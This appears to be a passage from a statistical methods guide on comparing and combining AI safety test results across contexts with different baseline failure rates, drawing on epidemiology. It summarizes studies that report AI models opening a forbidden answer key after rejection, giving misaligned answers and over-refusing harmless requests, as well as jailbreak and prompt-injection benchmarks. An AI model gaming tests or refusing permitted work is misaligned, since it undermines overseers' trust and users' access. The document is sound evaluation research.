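A positive value means that fine-tuning has made the safe response less likely, and a value of 0.69 means it is half as likely as before. For one fixed response, the value is the log risk ratio with the sign reversed. Any particular long response is extremely rare, so the log odds ratio is almost the same as the log risk ratio.

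An average over prompts can hide large degradation in a few responses. If 95 of 100 safe responses are as likely as before and the other five each have a degradation of 2, the average is only 0.1, but each of those five has become about seven times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of examples whose degradation exceeds a threshold. In their main experiments, the threshold is 0.1, a loss of about a tenth of the original probability, and they aim for at most 5% of examples to exceed it.

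The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so long responses cross a fixed threshold more easily. The log-probability of a 100-token refusal falls by 0.1 if each token becomes 0.1% less likely. More importantly, the measure covers only one exact wording. A fine-tuned model that refuses just as reliably in a different style will show a large degradation, and a model that is as likely as before to give its stock refusal may still have become more likely to comply when it doesn't give that refusal. Entesari and Fazlyab themselves set aside 700 harmful prompts to evaluate the fine-tuned models.

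## Testing which measure stays constant across baselines

A developer who has tested an intervention in one context usually wants to know what it will do in another. The simplest way to predict this is to assume that some measure of the effect stays constant, but the prediction can be badly wrong if a different measure is constant instead. Across three or more different baselines, at most one of the measures can be constant, unless the intervention does nothing or removes every failure. With only two baselines, two measures can both be constant by coincidence. For example, drops in the failure rate from 20% to 12% and from 88% to 80% are both 8 points, and both have an odds ratio of 0.55.

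Any claim that an effect "varies by context" is relative to the scale used to measure the effect. VanderWeele notes that this variation, which epidemiologists call interaction, can be present on one scale and absent on another. It can also be present on all scales.

### Carrying one effect to new baselines

Each measure has a formula that turns a new baseline into a predicted failure rate. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* calls these formulas effect functions. The table applies the effect from the agent tasks (B), where failures fell from 20% to 12%, to the baselines of ordinary use (A) and the adversarial prompts (C).

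| Measure held constant | Predicted p1 | At a 1% baseline | At a 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference, d = 8 points | p0 − d | −7% (impossible) | 82% |
| Risk ratio, r = 0.6 | r × p0 | 0.60% | 54% |
| Survival ratio, s = 1.1 | 1 − s(1 − p0) | −8.9% (impossible) | 89% |
| Odds ratio, w = 0.545 | w × p0 / (1 − p0 + w × p0) | 0.55% | 83% |
| Per-attempt hazard ratio, h = 0.573 | 1 − (1 − p0)^h | 0.57% | 73% |
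| Observed rate | | 0.5% | 75% |

At the 1% baseline, the risk, odds and hazard ratios give almost the same answer, between 0.55% and 0.60%. Testers would need about 80,000 outputs with the intervention to get a margin of error as small as that 0.05-point range. For a developer going from a moderate baseline to a low one, the choice among these three ratios hardly matters.

The choice of measure matters much more when the starting point is a test that provokes failure, as many safety tests do. If the effect measured in C is applied to a 1% baseline, the predicted failure rate is 0.83% with a constant risk ratio, 0.60% with a constant hazard ratio and 0.34% with a constant odds ratio. The highest prediction is about two and a half times the lowest.

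### Mechanisms that would keep a measure constant

Knowing how an intervention works can sometimes narrow the choice of measure. The risk ratio is constant for a filter that catches the same share of undesired outputs in every setting, but it will move toward 1 in C if adversarial outputs are harder for the filter to recognize.

The survival ratio stays constant across baselines when a faulty update makes a fixed share of acceptable outputs unacceptable and fixes no existing failures. If that share is 5%, the failure rate rises from 1% to about 6% in ordinary use, but only from 90% to 90.5% on adversarial prompts.

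Suppose each output has a hidden score, equal to a level set by the context plus random noise, and fails if the score passes a threshold. If an intervention lowers every score by the same amount, the distribution of the noise determines which measure stays constant. With logistic noise, which is symmetric and bell-shaped, the log-odds of failure fall by the same amount in every context, so the odds ratio is constant. With Gumbel noise, which is skewed, the hazard ratio is constant instead. Nobody observes the noise directly, so even a correct account of how the intervention works may not show which measure stays constant.

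A constant absolute difference needs a more unusual mechanism. For example, a software bug might turn two of every hundred outputs from acceptable to unacceptable in every context. Fixing the bug would then lower every failure rate by 2 percentage points.

### Failures repaired and failures caused

Many interventions both repair failures and cause new ones. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, describe this with what they call transition parameters. G is the share of would-be failures that remain failures under the intervention, and H is the share of would-be acceptable outputs that remain acceptable. They wrote about patients, but the arithmetic is the same for outputs:

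p1 = G × p0 + (1 − H) × (1 − p0).

If the intervention causes no new failures, H is 1 and G equals the risk ratio. If it repairs no failures, G is 1 and H equals the survival ratio. These two cases are the basis of Sheps's rule for choosing which outcome to count.

In their main example, a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and researchers want to predict its effect where the baseline is 10%. A constant risk ratio predicts 15%, a constant odds ratio 14.4%, a constant absolute difference 11% and a constant survival ratio 10.9%. If the drug doesn't prevent the side effect in anyone, it causes the side effect in about 1% of the people who would otherwise have been fine (1 in 98). The 15% prediction implies that it would do so in 5.6% of such people in the new population (5 in 90), merely because more people in that population would have had the side effect anyway.

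The gap can be much larger. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* takes a risk ratio of 3.2 for heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine, from a nationwide study in Israel, and applies it to a patient with a baseline risk of 1%. The predicted risk is 3.2% with the risk ratio, but about 1.003% with the survival ratio from the same study.

Risk ratios are most misleading when an intervention fixes some failures and causes others. Suppose fine-tuning corrects 95% of failures but turns 1% of acceptable outputs into failures in every context. From a baseline of 5%, the failure rate falls to 1.2%, a reduction of about three-quarters. From a baseline of 0.5%, it doubles to about 1%. Huitfeldt and colleagues use the same values to warn about this problem. If the baseline in ordinary use is 0.5%, a developer who had tested only at the 5% baseline would expect a large improvement but get about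 twice as many failures.

Medical researchers usually can't measure G and H, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. AI testers can get closer by sending the same prompts to both versions of a model. Suppose in B, 100 of the 200 original failures remain and 20 new ones appear among the 800 acceptable outputs. The total number of failures is still 120, but G is 0.5 and H is 0.975. At a 1% baseline, these values predict a failure rate of 3.0%, five times what the risk ratio predicts. Models often answer the same prompt differently across runs, so testers should also run the original model twice to see how many results change by chance.

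### The trouble with a constant odds ratio

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* proves that this kind of reasoning can't justify a constant odds ratio. If two contexts contain the same share of outputs that the intervention would repair or spoil, so does any mixture of the two. A measure that depended only on those shares would have the same value in the mixture, but the odds ratio generally doesn't. For example, an intervention that halves the odds of failure in two contexts might reduce the failure rate from 20% to 11.1% in one and from 90% to 81.8% in the other. In an equal mixture, the rate would fall from 55% to 46.5%, which is an odds ratio of 0.71 instead of 0.5.

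The proof doesn't rule out an intervention that shifts a hidden tendency, changing the probability of failure on every prompt. But by the same arithmetic, the effect can seem to vary between contexts even when it is identical on every prompt. If an intervention halves the odds of failure on every prompt, the odds ratio will be near 0.5 in a context made up of similar prompts, but may be 0.7 in one that mixes easy and hard prompts.

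*Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) compares risk ratios and odds ratios using simulated patients. When the simulated effect was constant on the log risk scale, the overall risk ratio between two treatments was the same in every population, but when the effect was constant on the log-odds scale, the overall odds ratio changed with the mix of patients.

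### Carrying results to a new population

Colnet and colleagues compare two ways of applying a trial's result to a new population. One is to carry over the rates themselves, which for AI means measuring p0 and p1 for each kind of prompt and reweighting them to match the new mix of prompts. This works for every measure, but it assumes that each kind of prompt fails equally often in both mixes. Testers therefore have to account for every characteristic that affects failure and differs between the mixes.

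The other approach is to carry over only the effect within each kind of prompt. This is a weaker assumption because it allows baselines to differ for reasons nobody has recorded. It can also require less data. In one simulation, six characteristics affected the outcome, and four of them differed between the populations. Carrying over the absolute difference required data on only two characteristics, while every other measure required all four.

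That simulation used a continuous outcome, like a pain score. With failure rates, the absolute difference can lose this advantage, as Colnet and colleagues acknowledge. If the risk ratio or the survival ratio is the same for every kind of prompt, it also has that value for any mix of them, which generally isn't true of the odds ratio.

Carrying a ratio over to a new population requires that population's baseline failure rate. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, point out that researchers can measure this rate where a treatment isn't yet in use. AI developers can often do so by testing or monitoring the existing system before they change it. The paper also shows how to use the baseline rate to carry over odds ratios, which Colnet and colleagues had ruled out.

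A medical study shows why the local baseline matters. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) combined a screening trial with data from a national health survey. Applying the trial's risks directly to the survey population underestimated six-year mortality by about 7%. The risk ratio was nearly the same whichever method the researchers used, so they recommend combining the ratio with the local baseline to estimate absolute effects.

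Even with a convenient measure, we still need to understand how the populations differ. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains that the predicted outcomes depend on the same characteristics whichever measure is used. The choice of measure only determines how much of that dependence is attributed to the baseline and how much to the effect.

### Do ratios really vary less?

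In medicine, ratios are usually considered more consistent than absolute differences. Deeks and colleagues advise against averaging absolute differences across trials unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be constant. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) tested the usual view on 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses (analyses that combine several studies) in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*. They used I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to sampling error. By one standard method, I² was zero for 48% of the absolute differences and about 56% of the risk ratios and odds ratios. The absolute difference had a higher I² than the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and a lower one in 10% to 15%.

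Some of this gap may come from the statistical methods. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, simulated a treatment that had no effect in one population and raised remission from 27% to 46% in another. The effect differs between the populations on any scale, but with 75 patients per group, a test on absolute differences would detect this 47% of the time and a test on odds ratios only 35%. They also found cases where the odds ratio test was more sensitive. I² has a similar weakness because it compares variation with sampling error. Zhao and colleagues present their findings as supporting evidence only.

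Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accept the point about sensitivity but say there are also theoretical grounds for expecting odds ratios to vary less. In one of their examples, a treatment raises a risk from 27% to 46%, and a group with a baseline above 81% can't have the same 19-point increase. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, generalized the argument. They considered every possible set of four rates, for two groups with and without treatment, and calculated how much room there is for the effect to be equal in both groups. The absolute difference leaves the least room and the odds ratio leaves the most.

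Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that the amount of room depends on which quantities are treated as basic. Describing the same possibilities with quantities other than the four rates can give the risk ratio more room than the odds ratio. People find it natural to think in terms of baseline rates, but the processes that produce the outcomes may not be structured around them.

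Baselines in AI tests are often too far apart for the absolute difference to stay constant, so the choice is between relative measures. Wang is right that a measure that could stay constant doesn't necessarily do so. The medical surveys are little help in choosing between risk ratios and odds ratios, since the two were about equally consistent there.

### A procedure for checking

One way to compare the measures is to plot p1 on the vertical axis against p0 on the horizontal, with one point per context and error bars in both directions, and add a curve for each measure using the formulas in the table above. A constant absolute difference gives a line parallel to the diagonal, a constant risk ratio gives a line through the bottom left corner, and a constant survival ratio gives a line through the top right corner. Constant odds and hazard ratios give curves that lie below the diagonal when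 the intervention helps.

Constant G and H also give a straight line, but it must meet the left edge of the plot at or above zero. A line through B and C would meet it at −6%, which would make H larger than 1, so no constant G and H can produce exactly those rates.

Each measure can be tested for an interaction between context and intervention. In a regression, this means including the context, the intervention and their product, and refitting the model for each measure. For two contexts with independent outputs, a calculator is enough. The test statistic is the difference between the two effects divided by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is conventionally significant.

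| Scale | Effect in B | Effect in C | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 8 points | 15 points | 3.0 |
| Log risk ratio | −0.51 | −0.18 | 3.0 |
| Log survival ratio | 0.10 | 0.92 | 7.4 |
| Log odds ratio | −0.61 | −1.10 | 2.7 |
| Log hazard ratio | −0.56 | −0.51 | 0.4 |

Only the hazard ratio is compatible with a constant effect across B and C. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a constant effect when data are scarce. Context A had only 15 failures in total, so its effect is compatible with B's on the risk, odds and hazard ratios.

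Testers can check a measure by using its value in one context to predict the failure rate with the intervention in another. C's hazard ratio predicts a rate of 12.6% in B, close to the observed 12%. C's risk ratio predicts 16.7%, its odds ratio 7.7% and its absolute difference 5%. With more contexts, testers can leave out each one in turn, predict its rate from the others, and compare the size of the errors for each measure.

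Deeks and colleagues warn against choosing a measure only because it looks most consistent, since that can make the combined result seem more precise than it is. Choosing the measure on some contexts and checking it on others is safer. Chance errors in p0 can also create a false link between the baseline and the size of the change. Contexts differ in more than their baselines, so a point far from every curve may just reflect a different kind of failure.

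### Inoculation midtraining

Two studies from 2026 show what such checks can and can't settle with real results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 120-billion-parameter model in advance that bad behavior belongs to one special setting. During midtraining, the stage between initial training on raw text and later fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented word.

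They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that put it in this mode, and tested it without those prompts. The comparison model had the same fine-tuning and system prompts but not the special documents. The table gives the average rates of misaligned answers.

| Test | Without the documents | With them | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio |
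|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions on the fine-tuning topics | 49% | 21% | 28 points | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Six broader tests of misalignment | 41% | 17% | 24 points | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The ratios are very similar across the two rows, which makes a constant relative effect look plausible, but results from another model make the absolute difference look constant instead. O'Brien and colleagues trained this model on a fresh set of documents of the same size, and its rates were 26% and 19%. Against the same comparison model, the drops are 23 and 22 points, and the risk ratios are 0.53 and 0.46.

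The baselines of 49% and 41% are too close for this test to show which measure stays constant. The published error bars don't help either, because they show variation across five fine-tuning datasets with different writing styles, not across repeated rounds of midtraining. The effect also varied with model size. The same recipe worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one.

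In the same paper, when the system prompt said in ordinary words that the model was in quarantine mode, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 21% to 51% on the fine-tuning topics and from 17% to 37% on the broader tests. The increase is larger on the fine-tuning topics by every measure in this section.

### Rejection and misbehavior

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* claims an interaction: two forms of fine-tuning reduced the effect of rejection on misbehavior. The original model, Gemma 3 27B, misbehaved in 49.2% of runs after seven neutral replies and in 64.7% after seven rejections of its work, an increase of 15.5 percentage points. The paper reports that training toward a joyful character reduced this increase by 12.5 points, and training on documents that reframe failure reduced it by 18.7 points.

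Both versions also lowered misbehavior after neutral replies, so the smaller increase could in principle be a side effect of the lower baseline. The table below shows the rates implied by the reported changes. It includes a third version, trained on calmly narrated solutions and on finding planted errors. That version shrank the increase by 3.8 points, but the reduction was not statistically clear.

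| Model | After neutral replies | After rejections | Increase | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2% | 64.7% | 15.5 points | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| Calm narration with error-finding | 34.5% | 46.2% | 11.7 points | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Joyful character | 32.5% | 35.5% | 3.0 points | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Reframing failure | 28.8% | 25.6% | −3.2 points | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The effect of rejection also shrinks on the log-odds scale. Rejection raised the log-odds of misbehavior by 0.64 in the original model but by only 0.13 in the joyful model, and it lowered them by 0.16 in the model trained to reframe failure. If the joyful model had kept the original odds ratio of 1.89, rejection would have added 15.2 points to its baseline of 32.5%. The lower baseline then explains only 0.3 of the 12.5 points by which the effect shrank. It would explain about 5 points if the risk ratio were constant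 instead, which still leaves more than half of the shrinkage unexplained.

For calm narration, whether the effect of rejection grew or shrank depends on the measure. It shrank in percentage points and by the odds ratio but grew slightly by the risk ratio.

The other two results hold on every scale, but that doesn't show why they occurred. The rates combine seven test settings, and almost all of the original model's extra misbehavior after rejection was opening a forbidden answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. The two forms of training may have made the model less sensitive to rejection, or just less inclined to open the file. Fitting the interaction separately in each setting would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and they ran each form of training only once. Both forms also made the model worse at some tasks.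 The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original, and the model trained to reframe failure became much worse at repairing faulty reasoning.

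## Combining results from contexts with different baselines

A developer who has tested an intervention in several contexts often wants one overall figure. In the running example, four ways of averaging the same results give overall relative reductions ranging from 21% to 46%.

| Method | Relative reduction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool equal numbers of outputs from each context | 21% | What share of the failures in this test set disappeared? |
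| Average the three relative reductions | 36% | How large is the reduction in a context picked at random from these three? |
| Take the geometric mean of the risk ratios | 37% | By what typical factor does the intervention multiply a failure rate? |
| Weight by traffic (99% A, 0.9% B, 0.1% C) | 46% | What share of failures in deployment will disappear? |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The risk ratios 0.50, 0.60 and 0.83 multiply to 0.25, whose cube root is 0.63, a reduction of 37%.

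Pooling means adding up the failures from all contexts before calculating the reduction. The result is an average of the separate reductions, weighted by each context's share of the baseline failures. With 1,000 outputs per context, the adversarial prompts (C) account for 900 of the 1,110 baseline failures, so the pooled reduction of 21% is close to C's 17%. In the traffic mix, ordinary use (A) is so common that it accounts for 79% of baseline failures, so the pooled reduction is close to A's 50%.

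The simple average gives every context the same weight, however many failures it has. That suits a developer who wants to know whether an intervention works across different kinds of situation. But the average depends on how testers divide the prompts into contexts. Splitting C into two contexts with identical rates would lower it from 36% to 31%.

Traffic weights are right for predicting what happens in deployment, but developers may not know the traffic well. If C made up 1% of outputs instead of 0.1%, and A's share shrank to match, the reduction would be 35% instead of 46%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each area of use by its practical importance, and allows the weights to be probability distributions when future use is uncertain. Developers can also multiply the weights by the harm each failure does.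 With the original traffic, if a failure in C did 100 times as much harm as one in A or the agent tasks (B), the intervention would reduce total harm by only 20%.

Medical researchers often weight studies by precision instead, giving each study a weight of one over the square of its standard error. On the log risk ratio scale, this gives C 96% of the weight and an overall reduction of 18%. Precision weights work well for estimating a risk ratio that is the same everywhere. Here the risk ratios in B and C clearly differ, so the 18% mostly reflects C having the most failures.

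Any choice of weights must be the same with and without the intervention. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts each from A and C without the intervention, but 400 from A and 1,600 from C with it. The pooled failure rate rises from 45.5% to 60.1%, even though the intervention lowered the failure rate in both contexts. This is confounding, because the mix of prompts changed along with the intervention. The tester can avoid it by first calculating the rates within each context, then using the same weights to combine the rates with and without the intervention.

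### Why odds ratios don't average

Pooled odds ratios can mislead even when the mix of contexts stays the same. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and an intervention lowers the failure rate from 10% to 3.6% in one and from 90% to 75% in the other. The odds fall from 1/9 to 1/27 in the first and from 9 to 3 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1/3 in each. The pooled failure rate falls from 50% to 39.3%, an odds ratio of 0.65. This makes the intervention look much weaker than it is in either context, even though there is no confounding.

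This happens because pooling averages failure rates, and the same change in failure rate corresponds to a different change in log-odds depending on the starting rate. One percentage point changes the log-odds by about 0.11 near 10% or 90%, but by only 0.04 near 50%. The pooled rate is in the middle of the scale, where a drop of 10.7 points is a fairly modest change in log-odds.

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for all contexts together is a weighted average of its values in each context. Colnet and colleagues require the weights to be positive, to add up to 1, and to depend only on each context's frequency and baseline. The last condition matters because if the weights could also depend on the results with the intervention, every measure would be collapsible. The table applies the definition to the two contexts above.

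| Measure | 10% baseline | 90% baseline | Pooled | Collapsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 6.4 points | 15 points | 10.7 points | Yes, weighted by share of outputs |
| Risk ratio | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.79 | Yes, weighted by share of baseline failures |
| Survival ratio | 1.07 | 2.5 | 1.21 | Yes, weighted by share of baseline acceptable outputs |
| Outputs per failure prevented | 15.6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | No, but the pooled value stays between the others |
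| Odds ratio | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | No |
| Per-attempt hazard ratio | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.72 | No |

The relative reduction is collapsible with the same weights as the risk ratio. The log risk ratio, however, is not directly collapsible, as *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* notes, so averaging the logs by share of outputs gives a different answer from pooling. This is why the running example has both a 37% and a 21%.

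When the odds ratio is the same in every context, pooling moves it toward 1 but never past it, according to the paper *Rothman diagrams* (2023). The distortion is large only if the shared odds ratio is far from 1 and the baselines are far apart. In a moderate example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment has an odds ratio of 2.72 in each of two equally common groups, with baselines of 18% and 62%, and the pooled odds ratio is about 2.2. Many AI tests have baselines much further apart.

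An average of the odds ratios within contexts and an odds ratio from pooled rates are both legitimate, but they measure different things. Medical statisticians call the first conditional and the second marginal. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) warns that they can favor different treatments. Suppose a rival intervention lowers the 10% failure rate to 1% but the 90% rate only to 88%. Its odds ratios are 0.09 and 0.81, and their geometric mean is 0.27, which is better than the first intervention's 0.33. But its pooled failure rate is 44.5%, compared with 39.3% for the first. If all failures are equally harmful, a developer deploying in this mix of contexts should choose the first intervention.

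### Headroom closed

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues had to combine results from several benchmarks for each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers tested whether AI agents could find training methods that fix such failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

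The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, or "headroom closed":

(new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

If the score is one minus the failure rate, the baseline score is 1 − p0, which leaves headroom of p0. Changing the failure rate to p1 changes the score by p0 − p1, so headroom closed is (p0 − p1)/p0, the relative reduction in failures. This doesn't hold for every benchmark in the study. One of the benchmarks for concealing uncertainty measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so its headroom is not a share of failures.

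Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. Where the score is the share of acceptable outputs, baseline failure rates were between 10% and 95%. This range left room for measurable improvement, but the results don't cover rare failures.

To get one score per alignment failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of the headroom closed on its benchmarks. In the running example, the geometric mean of 50%, 40% and 17% is 32%, slightly below the simple average of 36%. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't win by doing well on only some of them. When they scored a group of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the headroom. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% and −12%. The simple average of the three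 results is 20%, but the score under the geometric mean rule is zero.

This calculation differs from the one behind the 37% in the first table, which uses the geometric mean of the risk ratios. A geometric mean of the headroom closed depends most on the weakest result, while a geometric mean of the risk ratios depends most on the strongest. If an intervention removed every failure in just one context, its mean risk ratio would be zero, and the overall reduction would be 100%.

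The best score for sycophancy, 26%, shows how much one benchmark can affect a geometric mean. The winning method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so it must have closed about 8% on the third. The simple average would be 36%. If the third figure had been 2%, the score would have fallen to about 17%. With 200 test examples and a baseline failure rate of 50%, the change from 8% to 2% is a difference of six outputs.

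A low positive score isn't good evidence of improvement either. On deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods with a positive score did worse than the untrained model in simulated conversations (8.1 against 7.5 on a scale where higher is worse).

### The comparison with human researchers

For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average across several runs, while methods proposed by six human researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would overstate its method's performance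 by about 13 points.

The comparison also sets the best automated method against the average human one. Anthropic says that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. The automated researchers still did better, but by much less than 85% against 20%. Better evidence that their methods work comes from benchmarks the agents never saw, on which the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

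### When one zero is too harsh

Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten kinds of failure at once in two larger models, using ratings of simulated conversations. A plain geometric mean was too strict because the untrained models already did well on most of the ten, and one unimproved category would have reduced the score to zero. They instead took the geometric mean over the categories that improved and multiplied it by the share of categories that improved.

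This solves one problem, but it can make a small improvement score worse than none. The winning method for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6%, with improvements ranging from 9.4% for harmful uplift (help with dangerous activities) to 53.7% for sexual content. If harmful uplift hadn't improved at all, the score would have been 21.4%. If it had improved by 0.1%, the score would have been only 13.7%, because the geometric mean leaves out zeros but would have included the 0.1%. Any improvement in harmful uplift below about 8% would have scored worse than no improvement. Reporting all ten results, as the researchers did for this method, lets readers see such effects.

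They left needless refusals out of the average and set a cutoff for them instead. The highest-scoring method for the same model reached 48%, but they rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that cutoff, the agents could have more than doubled their score partly by making the model less useful.

### A hierarchical logistic model

None of these averages shows how much the effect varies between contexts or how certain it is in each one. A hierarchical logistic model estimates both. It starts by giving each context its own baseline. In context j, the log-odds of failure are

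- a_j without the intervention
- a_j + d_j with it.

The intercept a_j can take any value the data support, so the same model can include contexts with baselines of 1% and 90%. The effect d_j is the log odds ratio in context j. The UK AI Security Institute's logistic regression used one shared effect for each factor, but here the effects can differ between contexts. The model assumes that the d_j come from a normal distribution with mean D, the average effect, and standard deviation τ, the spread between contexts.

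The model estimates all these quantities together, and each context's estimate draws partly on the others. This is partial pooling. As an approximation, the weight on a context's own result is

τ² / (τ² + its squared standard error),

and the rest goes to the average effect. A context with plenty of data keeps an estimate close to its own result, while one with little data moves toward the average. If τ is zero, every context gets the same effect. If τ is very large, each context is on its own.

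For the running example, a standard shortcut from medical meta-analysis gives an average log odds ratio of −0.83 (an odds ratio of 0.43), with a spread of 0.29. The table shows the partly pooled estimates, converted back to the more familiar measures using each context's observed baseline.

| Context | Observed odds ratio | Weight on own result | Partly pooled odds ratio | Failure rate with the intervention | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
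|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.50 | 22% | 0.45 | 0.45% | 0.45 | 0.55 points |
| B: pressured agent tasks | 0.55 | 84% | 0.53 | 11.6% | 0.58 | 8.4 points |
| C: adversarial prompts | 0.33 | 84% | 0.35 | 75.8% | 0.84 | 14.2 points |

A had only 15 failures, so its estimate now depends mostly on B and C. With the traffic weights from the first table, the overall reduction rises from 46% to 50%, almost entirely because A's estimated reduction grew. Relying on B and C is reasonable if the intervention works in similar ways in all three contexts. But if ordinary use involves different kinds of failure, success against adversarial prompts is weak evidence of how well the intervention works there, and A needs more data.

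The conversion has to happen within each context before averaging, because odds ratios aren't collapsible. Applying the average odds ratio of 0.43 to the pooled baseline of 37% would give a predicted failure rate of 20%, but the observed pooled rate was 29%.

The model can also predict the effect in a new context. If the baseline failure rate is 10%, the average effect would lower it to 4.6%, with a 95% range of 2.3% to 8.9% after allowing for the spread in effects across contexts. This range is too narrow because it treats the spread as known, and three contexts are far too few to estimate it well. A full Bayesian model would also account for uncertainty about the spread.

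### Hierarchical models in AI testing

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a UK AI Security Institute framework for fitting such models to AI test results. It is designed for nested data, such as repeated attempts at tasks grouped into broader domains. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring this structure biased the estimates and could make AI models appear to differ when they didn't. Repeatedly resampling whole groups of results did account for the structure, but the estimates changed much more with the amount and balance of the data.

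Hierarchical models need more assumptions than simple averages. NIST found that, when well specified, they gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and used the data more efficiently to estimate uncertainty. It also notes that testers can check some of the extra assumptions, and that doing so may reveal problems with the benchmark.

A trial with human participants illustrates both the benefits and the risks of combining results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The outcome was success at a task, so a ratio above 1 means AI access helped.

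| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a micropipette | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 points | 1.58 | 1.65 |

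The effect is largest for cell culture when measured in percentage points or by the odds ratio, but largest for RNA quantification when measured by the risk ratio. None of the five differences was statistically significant. The main outcome, completing all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production), was even less informative, because four people with AI access and five without it succeeded.

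Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a hierarchical logistic model, with an extra term for each participant's skill. They then used the model to simulate each participant's success with and without AI, and calculated risk ratios. For completing the core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The apparent effect of AI changed from harmful to beneficial because partial pooling used evidence from the other tasks and from participants who completed only some of the tasks. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimated ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

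Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after the main one was inconclusive. They also compared versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Including individual skill greatly improved the predictions, but partial pooling across tasks hardly improved them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have similar effects, though the overall estimate was similar in every version. Prompts in an AI test play much the same role as participants in this trial, since some prompts are far more likely than others to produce a failure.

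### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning interventions have another source of variation. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Two models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds can have different failure rates. Testing one of them on thousands of prompts gives a precise failure rate for that model, but not for the training method.

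Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation. They fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary question-and-answer data, using five seeds for each setup and saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. This produced 150 models, including some trained on answers that one of the original models had written. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

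Fine-tuning on the answers supplied with the datasets made the models substantially less safe with every seed, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced models that fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap is noise in the test, since the score also changed when the researchers tested a single model five times. But with 440 requests, sampling noise alone would typically produce a range of about 5 points among five equally safe models, not 9. The 9-point range is the largest of many, so it indicates the upper end of the variation between training runs rather than the typical amount.

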